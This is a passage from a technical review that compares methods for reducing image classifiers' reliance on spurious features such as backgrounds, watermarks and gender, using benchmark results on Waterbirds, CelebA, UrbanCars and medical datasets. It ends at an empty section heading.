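In the first test, they gave each object seven new backgrounds: part of another photograph, a painting, and plain black, white, red, green and blue. They counted how often a model's answer stayed the same as its answer for the original photograph. In the second test, they counted how often the model's answer for a Mixed-Rand image matched the label of the image's background.

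| Last layer trained on | Answer unchanged by a new background | Answer matches the background's label |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 87.5% | 14.8% |
| Mixed-Rand images | 92.4% | 11.2% |
| Both | 93.1% | 11.7% |

The new backgrounds changed 12.5% of the answers before retraining and 7.6% or 6.9% afterwards, a reduction of 39% to 45%. The test included paintings and plain colours, so the result isn't limited to the kind of background in the retraining images. Some of the remaining changes probably have other causes. For example, cutting out an object can damage its edges, and a dark object is hard to see against black.

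The figures in the last column make more sense if they include images in which the object and the random background happen to have the same label. Kirichenko and colleagues describe them as the share of images for which the network chose the background's label and not the object's. But the first network was about 86% accurate on Mixed-Rand images, so it made mistakes on only about 14% of them, fewer than the 14.8% in the table. If the nine labels are equally common among the backgrounds, a network that ignored the background would still match its label 11.1% of the time. On this reading, the first network was 3.7 points above that level and the retrained ones were only 0.1 and 0.6 points above it, so retraining removed nearly all of the background's effect on the networks' answers.

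Retraining the last layer on both kinds of image also reduced accuracy on the original photographs only slightly. A small drop is expected because the background helps predict the label in those photographs. A vision transformer gave similar results.

Reliance on texture was harder to reduce. Texture isn't always a spurious feature, because an animal's coat can be good evidence of its species, but ImageNet classifiers depend on it much more than people do. One test uses images whose shape and texture match different labels, and counts how often the classifier chooses the label that matches the shape. To make a classifier rely more on shape, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on stylised images, which are ImageNet photographs with their original textures removed. They compared the retrained classifier with networks that other researchers had trained from scratch on such images.

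| Training | Answers that follow shape | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet training | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| New last layer, stylised images | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| New last layer, stylised and ordinary images | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Whole network, stylised images | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Whole network, stylised and ordinary images | 34.7% | 74.6% |

With both kinds of image, a new last layer did nearly as well as training the whole network, but with stylised images only it did much worse, at 34.0% compared with 81.4%. A network trained on ordinary photographs evidently represents some information about shape, but a new last layer can't extract enough of it to make shape dominant.

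### Changing only one attribute

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma's experiment on handwritten digits came closest to measuring reliance directly. Each image showed a 3 or a 4 in red or green. One label covered red 3s and green 4s, and the other covered green 3s and red 4s, so a classifier needed both the digit and its colour. The spurious attribute was whether the digit was upright or turned by 90 degrees. This matched the label in 50% to 99% of the images, depending on the version of the dataset.

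They compared ERM and JTT with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that have the same relationship with the label in different parts of the training data, and with their own method, AutoACER. AutoACER adds a penalty for each attribute,

[(f(x) − f(x′)) − τ]²,

where x′ is the image with the attribute changed and τ is an estimate of the attribute's real effect on the label. For rotation, the right value of τ is zero, and the penalty then punishes any change in the output when the digit turns.

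AutoACER had a substantially lower ΔProb than the other methods at every strength of the association, as expected, since it trains on almost the same quantity that ΔProb measures. Its success with poor estimates of τ is more surprising. When rotation matched the label in 99% of the images, the two estimation methods put τ at 0.27 and 0.31 instead of zero.

The average accuracy across groups was similar for all the methods except JTT, which did worse. The researchers didn't test group DRO. As in the Waterbirds comparison, JTT may not have had a fair chance. The researchers gave the misclassified images only two or four times the normal weight, and they chose between settings by overall validation accuracy. The overall pattern was similar when they instead chose settings by a combination of group accuracy and ΔProb. There is therefore still no direct evidence that JTT reduces reliance on a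 spurious feature, but neither study rules out that a well-tuned version would.

### Training on swapped backgrounds

A developer who can edit images to test a classifier can also train on the edited images. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) describes a method that keeps the object in each training image and replaces its surroundings. On Waterbirds, this considerably improved accuracy on conflicting test images and left accuracy on aligned ones about the same. The paper also compares saliency maps with the bird's location. The method whose maps matched the bird best had the worst accuracy on conflicting images, which is another sign that such maps are a poor guide to reliance.

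That approach requires the outline of the object in every training image. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, need outlines for only a few hundred. Their method, AutoBackSwap, works as follows:

1. Divide each of a few hundred images into a 16-by-16 grid and mark the squares that show the object. For Waterbirds, one person marked 287 images in a little over four hours.
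2. Train a small network on these images to find the object, and run it on the whole training set.
3. Cut out the objects and let an image generator fill the holes in the backgrounds.
4. Train the classifier on objects pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds, with small changes in size, position and angle.

The researchers trained each method on the full Waterbirds training set and again without its 240 conflicting images. The table gives worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50.

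| Method | All training images | Without conflicting images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Group DRO's 82.2% is lower than in most other comparisons, probably because the researchers used average accuracy to decide when to stop training. Without conflicting images, group DRO and DFR have no examples in which the usual association fails, and both did worse than ERM. AutoBackSwap creates such images itself, and its score fell by less than a point when none were supplied. Using a vision transformer, it reached 90.8% with the conflicting images and 89.8% without them.

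Roder and Schweighofer measured only accuracy, but accuracy this high limits how often the background can change the answer. With two possible labels, swapping the background can change the answer for a bird only if the network gets that bird wrong on one of the two backgrounds. If no group has more than 7.8% errors, a swap can change the answer for at most 15.6% of birds of either type. For the group DRO network trained on all the images, the limit is 35.6%. These limits apply only to the answer, and a swap could still change the scores without changing the answer.

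Training on edited copies doesn't guarantee low reliance. In Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma's experiment on tweets, the one method with a higher ΔProb than ERM used edited copies. Swapping backgrounds is probably a more reliable edit than rewriting tweets, and the network that Xiao and colleagues trained on random backgrounds had a background gap close to zero.

The method also can't help with a spurious feature that is part of the object, and it depends on finding the whole object. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers marked only the squares that lay completely inside the bird, but marking too many squares did little harm.

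### Where the measurements agree

The table compares the direct measurements for group DRO, DFR and FLAC, including Chew and Wang's earlier result for DFR on two-part images.

| Method and data | Measure | Ordinary training | Robust training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, Waterbirds | Relative change, water | 0.35 | 0.25 | 29% |
| Group DRO, CelebA | Relative change, male | −0.052 | 0.025 | 52% in size |
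| Group DRO, X-rays with dots | SCLS | 0.80 | 0.12 | 85% |
| Group DRO, X-rays with devices | SCLS | 0.76 | 0.22 | 71% |
| FLAC, CelebA | Relative change, male | −0.081 | −0.039 | 52% |
| DFR, ImageNet-9 | Answers changed by a new background | 12.5% | 6.9% | 45% |
| DFR, Dominoes | Spurious digit's share of the total effect | 30% | 18% | 39% |

All seven values moved towards zero. Because the measures have different weaknesses, a flaw in one of them is unlikely to have produced the whole pattern. The percentages aren't comparable, because the same percentage fall in SCLS or relative change can correspond to very different falls in reliance.

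Group DRO's results on Waterbirds and the X-rays look more alike after training than before it. The ratio for medical devices fell from 0.86 to 0.25, which is also the relative change for water after group DRO. In both cases, the second classifier made some errors in recognising the spurious feature. The detector recognised the dots perfectly, and their ratio ended at 0.13. Part of the 0.25 on Waterbirds may therefore come from the water classifier's errors, although a dot is also simpler than a background and may be easier for a network to learn to ignore.

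The two DFR experiments differ in how much reliance remained after retraining. On ImageNet-9, retraining seems to have removed nearly all of the background's effect on the classifier's answers. On Dominoes, it removed less than half of the difference between the ERM network and one trained without the spurious association. The amount of data may explain this. Kirichenko and colleagues had up to 45,000 images with random backgrounds for retraining, while DFR normally uses a small balanced set. Both experiments have a reference level for a classifier that makes little or no use of the spurious feature, but the group DRO experiments have none, so nobody can yet tell how much of the effect that remains on Waterbirds or the X-rays is real reliance.

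## What happens when the group labels miss a spurious feature?

Group DRO can protect against a spurious feature only if its groups separate images by that feature, because it changes how much each group counts but not the mix of images inside a group. Suppose that in Waterbirds, on either background, 95% of waterbird photographs had a watermark and 95% of landbird photographs had none. The usual four groups don't separate images by watermark, so a classifier that used only the watermark would be 95% accurate in every group, and no choice of group weights would change that accuracy.

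### Groups that work against each other

Groups can also separate a feature only partly. Zhou and colleagues give an example, restated here with birds, in which two groups are the same size and half of the images in each have a land background.

| Share of waterbirds | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Among images on land | 50% | 0% |
| Among images on water | 100% | 50% |

To weaken the link between water and waterbirds, training would have to give more weight to landbirds on water, which are all in group 2. But every bird on land in group 2 is a landbird, so giving that group more weight also strengthens the link between land and landbirds. If group 1 has weight q, the share of waterbirds is q/2 on land and (1 + q)/2 on water, so the difference is 50 percentage points whatever q is.

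To test this on photographs, the researchers divided CelebA into two groups with opposite associations.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond man | 65,487 | 1,387 |
| Non-blond woman | 22,880 | 48,749 |
| Blond man | 0 | 1,387 |
| Blond woman | 22,880 | 0 |

In group 1, half of the women are blond and none of the men are. In group 2, it is the other way round. The conflict is less complete than in the bird example, because a weight of about 31% on group 1 would make 8.3% of both women and men blond, so gender would not predict hair colour. But nothing steers group DRO to that weight, since it responds only to which group has the higher loss.

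Zhou and colleagues' remedy, group-conditional DRO, also reweights the images within each group. The images with the highest losses get a weight of 1/β and the rest get n_g/N, where n_g is the size of the group and N the size of the training set. The share of images that get the higher weight is

β(N − n_g)/(N − βn_g),

which is smaller for larger groups. With β = 0.1, the value used for this CelebA split, about 3,600 images in group 2 get a weight of 10 and the others get 0.32. If the network does badly on blond men, all 1,387 of them can be among those 3,600. The group weights change at every step, but the image weights change only once per epoch or when worst-group accuracy on the validation images falls.

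The table gives worst-group accuracy, always measured on the correct groups. MultiNLI is the text dataset with negation words as the spurious feature. The tweets have labels such as "hateful" and "spam", and the imperfect groups separate them only by the writer's dialect.

| Training | CelebA | MultiNLI | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 40.1% | 70.8% | 34.3% |
| Group DRO, correct groups | 86.1% | 77.9% | 56.0% |
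| Group DRO, imperfect groups | 42.9% | 69.7% | 35.2% |
| Group-conditional DRO, imperfect groups | 82.9% | 75.3% | 48.4% |

With imperfect groups, group DRO was hardly better than ERM, while group-conditional DRO recovered most of the improvement. On CelebA, group-conditional DRO's average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 95.8% for group DRO with the same groups. Seo and Han reached almost the same worst-group accuracy with an ERM network by changing only the decision threshold, so the CelebA result isn't good evidence of lower reliance on gender. Zhou and colleagues chose between versions of each network using validation images sorted into the correct groups, so someone still had to know what the spurious feature was.

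### Two spurious features at once

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars to test what happens when training data contain two spurious features. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each image shows a car pasted onto an urban or country background, such as an alley or a forest road, beside an urban or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. According to the paper's 2023 supplement, there are 4,000 training images per label, so neither matches in ten images of each kind of car.

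The researchers report how far accuracy drops when the background, the object or both conflict with the car, compared with average accuracy on data like the training set. They gave some methods labels for the background or the object, but not both. Domain-independent training (DI) learns separate label scores for each value of the labelled feature.

| Method | Features labelled | Average accuracy | Drop, background conflicts | Drop, object conflicts | Drop, both conflict |
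|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| DFR | Both | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
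| DFR | Background | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| DFR | Object | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| DI | Both | 89.0% | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| DI | Background | 94.7% | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| DI | Object | 94.2% | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |

When the group labels covered only one feature, every method reduced the drop for that feature and increased it for the other. If the labels distinguish only backgrounds, the object still matches the car in 95% of the images in each group, so reweighting the groups cannot change that percentage.

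Labelling both features solves this problem but makes the groups very small. Subsampling to eight equal groups leaves about 80 training images, which explains the method's low average accuracy. Each additional two-valued feature would double the number of groups.

### Does suppressing one feature increase reliance on the other?

The accuracies Li and colleagues report don't establish their conclusion that suppressing one spurious feature amplifies reliance on the other. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves for a simple linear model that accuracy can fall on images where one feature conflicts with the label even if the classifier gives that feature no more weight than before. Suppose the car adds 2 to the score for the right label. The background adds 3 if it matches the car and subtracts 3 if it doesn't, and the object adds or subtracts 2.5 in the same way. The classifier is right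 if the total is above zero.

| Image | Original score | Score without the background's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both match | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Only the background conflicts | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Only the object conflicts | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both conflict | −3.5 | −0.5 |

The classifier got images with a conflicting object right only because the background compensated for the object. Without the background's contribution, it gets them wrong, even though swapping the object changes the score by 5 in both columns. In Alavi's model, removing a spurious feature in this way never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower the accuracy of other groups.

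An experiment on bird photographs with two spurious features, background and watermark, fits this account. When Alavi trained a network on images with randomly replaced backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark conflicted fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising both features raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

On UrbanCars, Alavi also measured reliance more directly, by giving each test image a new background or object and counting how many answers changed. PEEL, Alavi's own method, trains on images with both features randomised. Group DRO and DFR had labels for both features in this test.

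| Training | Drop, background conflicts | Drop, object conflicts | Answers changed by a new background | Answers changed by a new object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 8.3 | 10.1 | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| JTT | 1.2 | 16.4 | 14.6% | 13.7% |
| Group DRO | 6.8 | 4.3 | 8.6% | 5.4% |
| DFR | 4.8 | 3.4 | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| PEEL | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

A new object changed fewer answers after JTT than after ERM. Alavi, like Li and colleagues, nevertheless describes JTT as amplifying the object's effect, because accuracy drops by 16.4 points under JTT and 10.1 under ERM when only the object conflicts with the car. This comparison is misleading because it covers only images whose background matches the car. If matching and conflicting backgrounds are equally common, Alavi's accuracies imply that a conflicting object lowered accuracy by 32 points under ERM and 16 under JTT.

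The same calculation for Li and colleagues' networks gives a different result when a label is missing. Group DRO increased the accuracy lost to a conflicting object from 33 to 40 points when only backgrounds were labelled, and the accuracy lost to a conflicting background from 37 to 44 points when only objects were labelled. The unlabelled feature therefore determined somewhat more answers, though the increase is much smaller than the table of drops suggests. The increase could also occur without any change in the feature's weight, as in the example with scores, and nobody seems to have run the swap test on a group DRO network with one feature unlabelled.

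The model's weight on the missed feature may also rise. Khani and Liang proved that this can happen in linear models. In *MiMu* (2025), an image classifier seemed to rely less on a spurious background when the training images also had a spurious watermark, so removing the watermark might make the classifier rely more on the background.

Alavi directly measured reliance on the background with a swap test on Waterbirds, where the groups do separate the spurious feature. Changing the background changed 13.1% of answers after ERM, 12.9% after JTT, 9.6% after group DRO, 8.4% after DFR and 1.5% after PEEL. Group DRO's figure is 27% lower than ERM's, close to the 29% fall in relative change that Cohen and colleagues measured. PEEL's low figure suggests that most of group DRO's 9.6% is real reliance on the background rather than an effect of the editing. However, Alavi didn't search for good settings,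 and this group DRO network's worst-group accuracy, 86.3%, is below the best published results.

### Inferring groups from errors

Group labels can't account for a spurious feature that nobody has noticed. Li and colleagues found such a feature in ImageNet, where many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points.

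Some methods therefore infer the groups. JTT and several others do so from a first network's mistakes, assuming that this network mostly follows the spurious feature. Garg and colleagues state the assumption as a probability: the network's answer matches the spurious feature with probability 1 − ε, in aligned and conflicting images alike. If the spurious feature matches the label in a share ρ of the images, the share of conflicting images among the mistakes is

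(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this share is 72%. If ε rises to 0.2, it falls to 17%, because aligned images are so common that even a modest error rate on them produces most of the mistakes. JTT's actual share in Waterbirds was well below 72%, because about half of the images it selected were waterbirds on water.

Garg and colleagues' method trains a network with separate branches for images that are easy or hard for it to classify. The hard branches received 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men. In a dataset of skin lesions where coloured patches are the spurious feature, the hard branches received only 47% of the benign lesions without a patch.

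Errors are even less informative when there are two spurious features. Suppose the first network for UrbanCars used only the background. Its mistakes would be exactly the images with a conflicting background, and the object would match the car in 95% of them, as in the other images. Giving the mistakes more weight would weaken the link between background and car but leave the link between object and car unchanged.

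Li and colleagues observed something close to this. After one epoch of ERM, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The table shows how the length of this first training affected JTT and EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning). EIIL tries to split the training images into two parts so that the relationship between the first network's answers and the labels differs as much as possible between them.

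| Method | Epochs of first training | Drop, background conflicts | Drop, object conflicts | Drop, both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| JTT | 1 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT | 2 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL | 1 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL | 2 | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |

One extra epoch was enough to reverse which feature the methods corrected.

### Inferring groups from clusters and small changes

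Other methods look for groups in the network's representation or outputs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, compute the average representation of each label and treat an image as conflicting if it lies closer to another label's average than to its own. In their simplified model, the core feature has strength 1 and the spurious feature has strength B. The method separates aligned from conflicting images only if

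(2ρ − 1)B² > 1,

so the spurious feature has to be the stronger of the two. For ρ = 0.95, B must be above 1.05, and for ρ = 0.6 it must be above 2.2. If no images with some label lie on the wrong side, the method leaves that label out when it estimates what the representation would look like without the spurious feature. A classifier could still rely on a weaker spurious feature there.

Extending the model to two equally strong spurious features shows that the method could find only the images in which both conflict with the label, which make up 0.25% of UrbanCars. When only one conflicts, the two features' effects on the distances cancel, and the image stays closer to its own label's average. The researchers didn't test the method with two equally strong features. Across five datasets, they report an average gain of about 20% in worst-group accuracy over ERM.

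*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) applies a fixed disturbance to each training image and records whether a fully trained network's prediction changes. Balancing the data with groups inferred this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, while balancing with the true groups gave 85.8%. This suggests that images whose background conflicts with the type of bird often lie close to the decision threshold, although an image can also lie close to the threshold because the bird is hard to see.

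Clustering doesn't always find useful groups. When Zhou and colleagues sorted tweets into eight clusters by meaning, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 32.8%, slightly below ERM's 34.3%. Group-conditional DRO reached 45.1%, but its average accuracy was 9 points lower than ERM's.

Alavi's November 2026 comparison covers several of these methods under the same conditions. SPARE clusters a network's outputs early in training. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, instead search a trained network's representation for patterns that lead to unreliable predictions, then retrain the network to ignore them. They argue that group labels often miss subtle features. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and its last column is for one of the harder versions of Spawrious.

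| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1% | 44.8% | 20.0% | 55.1% |
| EIIL | 76.8% | 44.4% | 25.1% | 50.5% |
| SPARE | 76.4% | 45.4% | 22.9% | 49.7% |
| JTT | 80.6% | 49.8% | 71.2% | 53.7% |
| ShortcutProbe | 85.6% | 82.4% | 88.5% | 55.1% |
| Group DRO, true groups | 86.3% | 87.6% | 80.5% | 80.1% |

EIIL and SPARE were hardly better than ERM on any of the four. Garg and colleagues' table lists much higher published results for EIIL, 87.3% on Waterbirds and 81.3% on CelebA, but those versions used group labels on the validation images. Alavi's versions didn't, and they used the same training settings for all the methods. With its authors' settings, SPARE improved to 32.3% on UrbanCars but fell to 20.6% on CelebA. Much of the benefit of inferred groups may therefore depend on having some true group labels for choosing the settings.

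ShortcutProbe did better than group DRO on UrbanCars without any group labels. Changing the background changed only 5.6% of its predictions, and changing the object changed only 3.0%. Part of this success may come from training on UrbanCars validation images, in which neither spurious feature predicts the label. Hill and colleagues found that better-balanced images can explain gains from retraining a last layer. For Spawrious, Alavi took the validation images from the training set, so they had the same spurious associations, and ShortcutProbe did no better than ERM.

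### Several spurious features in pretrained models

UrbanCars remains difficult even for large pretrained models. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested methods that edit the representations of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, without retraining it. These methods are not robust optimisation, so the results are evidence about the problem's difficulty, not about group DRO.

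Several of the methods use a language model to guess the spurious features from the label names, then remove the matching directions from the representation. The table gives a linear classifier's lowest accuracy on the edited representations among the groups in which both background and object conflict.

| Method | Features guessed by a language model | True features named |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 38.7% | 38.7% |
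| PRISM | 3.2% | 17.7% |
| PRISM-mini | 11.3% | 21.0% |
| RoboShot | 8.1% | Not tested |

A language model can predict that country cars often appear on country roads, but it is unlikely to predict a cow pasted beside the car. Even with the true features named, both versions of PRISM performed worse than the unedited representation, so incorrect predictions were only part of the problem. Mertia and colleagues found that the directions for background and object overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58, and suggest that removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use. They also think the edits remove information about the car itself. Average accuracy fell too, from 81.2% to 67.9% for PRISM with the true features named.

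The paper's own method needs no description of the spurious features. It finds pairs of images that have different labels but very similar representations. In UrbanCars, 94.8% of these pairs share a background type, an object type or both, compared with 18.1% of all pairs with different labels. The method then learns one linear transformation that moves such pairs apart while keeping images with the same label together. This raised accuracy in the worst of the groups where both features conflict to 81.2%, and average accuracy to 90.6%. The percentages reported for the other methods are consistent with a group of only 62 test images, so small differences between those methods could easily be chance, but a rise from 38.7% to 81.2% is far too large for that.

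## Do the gains hold with little data or in a new hospital?

Group DRO still improves a classifier when only a handful of training images break the usual association, but it often helps much less than on the full benchmarks. Gains from robust methods at one hospital don't reliably carry over to others.

### Eight images per conflicting group

Delzer and Bender tested correction methods with far fewer conflicting images than the full benchmarks contain, as might happen in medicine. They cut four datasets to 1,000 images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version of each dataset, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of images, which left eight training and two validation images in each conflicting group. In the asymmetric version, they split one label's images evenly between the two values of the spurious feature, so only one group was rare. A fifth dataset,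 Follicles, kept its natural proportions, with 1,205 training images and 93 in the smallest group.

| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small red square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smile | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour cells in a tissue sample | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
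| Follicles | Layers of cells around an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

For each dataset, they trained a ResNet-18 from random weights with ERM and then tried to correct it with five methods. Besides group DRO and DFR, they used three methods that build on explanations of a network's decisions. Two of these, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, estimate a direction v in the network's representation that goes with the spurious feature. P-ClArC moves every image to the same position along v, so that later layers can't use it. RR-ClArC retrains the network with an added penalty,

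λ(∇f(a) · v)²,

where a is the image's representation and f(a) the network's output. The penalty is large if a small step along v would change the output, so it targets reliance more directly than group DRO's objective does.

The third method, CFKD (counterfactual knowledge distillation), edits images until the network's prediction changes. A teacher, such as a medical expert, checks whether the core feature has changed. If it hasn't, the edited image is added to the training set with its original label. In this study, the network's last layer was then retrained on the enlarged set.

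The table gives test accuracy averaged over the four groups, with worst-group accuracy in brackets, both in per cent. All methods that need group labels used the true labels.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 (1.8) | 52.1 (4.8) | 61.3 (50.3) | 78.6 (37.3) | 79.6 (53.6) | 94.5 (88.3) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 (12.0) | 73.9 (50.0) | 77.1 (58.8) | 85.2 (63.0) | 92.4 (81.0) | 91.5 (78.0) |
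| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 (7.3) | 57.5 (34.1) | 56.3 (4.8) | 65.9 (27.6) | 68.7 (32.6) | 79.6 (51.2) |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 (1.0) | 58.2 (1.5) | 64.0 (42.7) | 65.6 (14.3) | 80.5 (65.4) | 86.6 (84.4) |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 (38.2) | 73.1 (35.8) | 73.0 (39.4) | 74.4 (38.8) | 74.5 (55.8) | 79.1 (52.1) |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 (40.6) | 76.9 (41.8) | 77.2 (43.0) | 77.1 (55.8) | 78.6 (66.1) | 87.2 (67.9) |
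| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 (9.2) | 63.2 (23.0) | 72.6 (53.9) | 72.1 (62.6) | 81.3 (68.7) | 78.7 (45.9) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 (42.1) | 81.8 (60.5) | 81.0 (75.6) | 81.5 (65.3) | 75.1 (54.9) | 75.4 (36.2) |
| Follicles | 72.5 (48.1) | 82.7 (70.8) | 79.2 (66.7) | 76.6 (66.7) | 79.8 (66.7) | 83.9 (66.7) |

Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than DFR on seven of the nine datasets, but higher average group accuracy on only five. Across the nine, group DRO raised average group accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 4.2 for DFR, 14.3 for RR-ClArC and 19.4 for CFKD. Asymmetric Camelyon17 was an exception, where group DRO had the best worst-group accuracy and CFKD did worse on that measure than the uncorrected network.

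On asymmetric CelebA Blond, which has eight blond men in its training set, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy only from 40.6% to 43.0%. With the full training set, Sagawa and colleagues raised it from almost the same figure to 88.3%. The two studies differ in other ways, but the shortage of blond men probably explains much of the gap.

Squares shows reliance on spurious features more directly. Apart from the square's position and some noise, each image is defined by its foreground and background brightness, so Delzer and Bender could plot a network's prediction for every combination of the two. On the symmetric version, the ERM network's prediction depended almost entirely on the background. After group DRO training, the network classified about half of the conflicting images correctly.

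But the network also got worse at the aligned images. Accuracy was at least 50.3% in every group and averaged 61.3%, so the aligned groups can't have averaged more than 72.3%. The gap in accuracy between aligned and conflicting images therefore shrank from nearly 100 points to at most 22. Guessing would be right half the time, so the network still used the foreground poorly.

### Was the comparison fair to group DRO?

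Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a network already trained with ERM, so that every method started from the same point. On seven of the nine datasets, the ERM-trained network classified every training image correctly. Its losses were close to zero in all groups, so group DRO had little loss left to reduce, even with the strong regularisation used here. Group DRO might have done better if it had been used from the start of training.

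DFR had a similar problem. On every dataset except Follicles, its balanced set contained only 32 images from the training set, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly. On Follicles, the balanced set had 372 images, of which the network initially classified 81.6% correctly, and average group accuracy rose by 10 points.

CFKD and DFR both retrained only the last layer, yet on symmetric Squares CFKD reached 94.5% and DFR 52.1%. The ERM network's representation must therefore have contained enough information about the foreground for a last layer to use, so DFR probably failed because it lacked useful images rather than because the network hadn't learned the core feature.

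CFKD's lead should also be treated with some caution, because both researchers who ran the comparison had helped to develop the method. Bender devised it with other colleagues, and both researchers worked on the further development described in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025). In the comparison, the teacher was not a human expert but a network trained on data without the spurious association. It gave CFKD information that the other methods didn't have, although they in turn had group labels. With four edits for each of 1,000 images, a human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 pictures.

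### Group labels from heatmaps

A developer who doesn't know the group labels can try to infer them from how the network seems to reach its answers. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) computes a saliency map, or heatmap, for each image, then clusters the images by how similar their heatmaps are. One measure of the similarity between heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ is exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If a network recognises some smiles by the mouth and others by the watermark, the two sets of images should form separate clusters, which a person can inspect and label.

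Automatic clustering almost never gave Delzer and Bender usable labels, so they outlined most clusters by eye. They already knew which spurious feature to look for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results. The labels were nearly perfect for Squares, but for symmetric CelebA Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images into one of the rare groups and only 20% of them had the right watermark label.

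For CelebA Blond, the researchers found no usable labels, because the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. In symmetric Camelyon17, SpRAy picked out a black bar that happened to appear only in images of healthy tissue. These clusters may reflect other spurious features that the networks used. SpRAy is meant to find such features, but labels for them don't help correct reliance on gender or colour cast.

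On asymmetric Camelyon17, replacing the true labels with labels from SpRAy lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 75.6% to 38.6%, below the uncorrected network's 42.1%. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, the same replacement raised worst-group accuracy from 4.8% to 40.8%, even though many of SpRAy's labels for the rare groups were wrong. An improvement from worse labels suggests that chance played a large part.

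### Choosing a model with two images per group

Much of that chance comes from the validation images. For all methods except CFKD, Delzer and Bender kept the version of the network with the highest average group accuracy on the validation set. In the symmetric datasets, each aligned group has 98 validation images and each conflicting group has two. Classifying one more conflicting image correctly therefore raises the average by 12.5 points, as much as classifying 49 more aligned images correctly.

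A network that is right on 30% of conflicting images has a 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, chance of classifying all four in the validation set correctly. If a developer tries 50 such networks and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets all four right is about one in three. A network that is right on 80% of conflicting images has a 59% chance of getting at least one of the four wrong. With two images in a group, the standard error of the group's accuracy can be as high as 35 percentage points, and reducing that maximum to 5 points would take 100 images.

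Trying more settings gives a developer more chances to pick a poor network. On Follicles, the P-ClArC network with the best validation result reached an average group accuracy of 76.6% on the test images, while another setting would have reached 81.1%. Delzer and Bender think Group DRO's results were more consistent because it had fewer settings to tune. Group DRO still required choosing the best of several hundred epochs.

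CFKD instead uses what Bender, Delzer and colleagues call feedback accuracy, the share of edited validation images in which the teacher agrees that the core feature has changed. This measure needs no group labels and is more closely related to reliance on spurious features than accuracy is, but it depends on a good teacher and good edits.

### Moving to a new hospital

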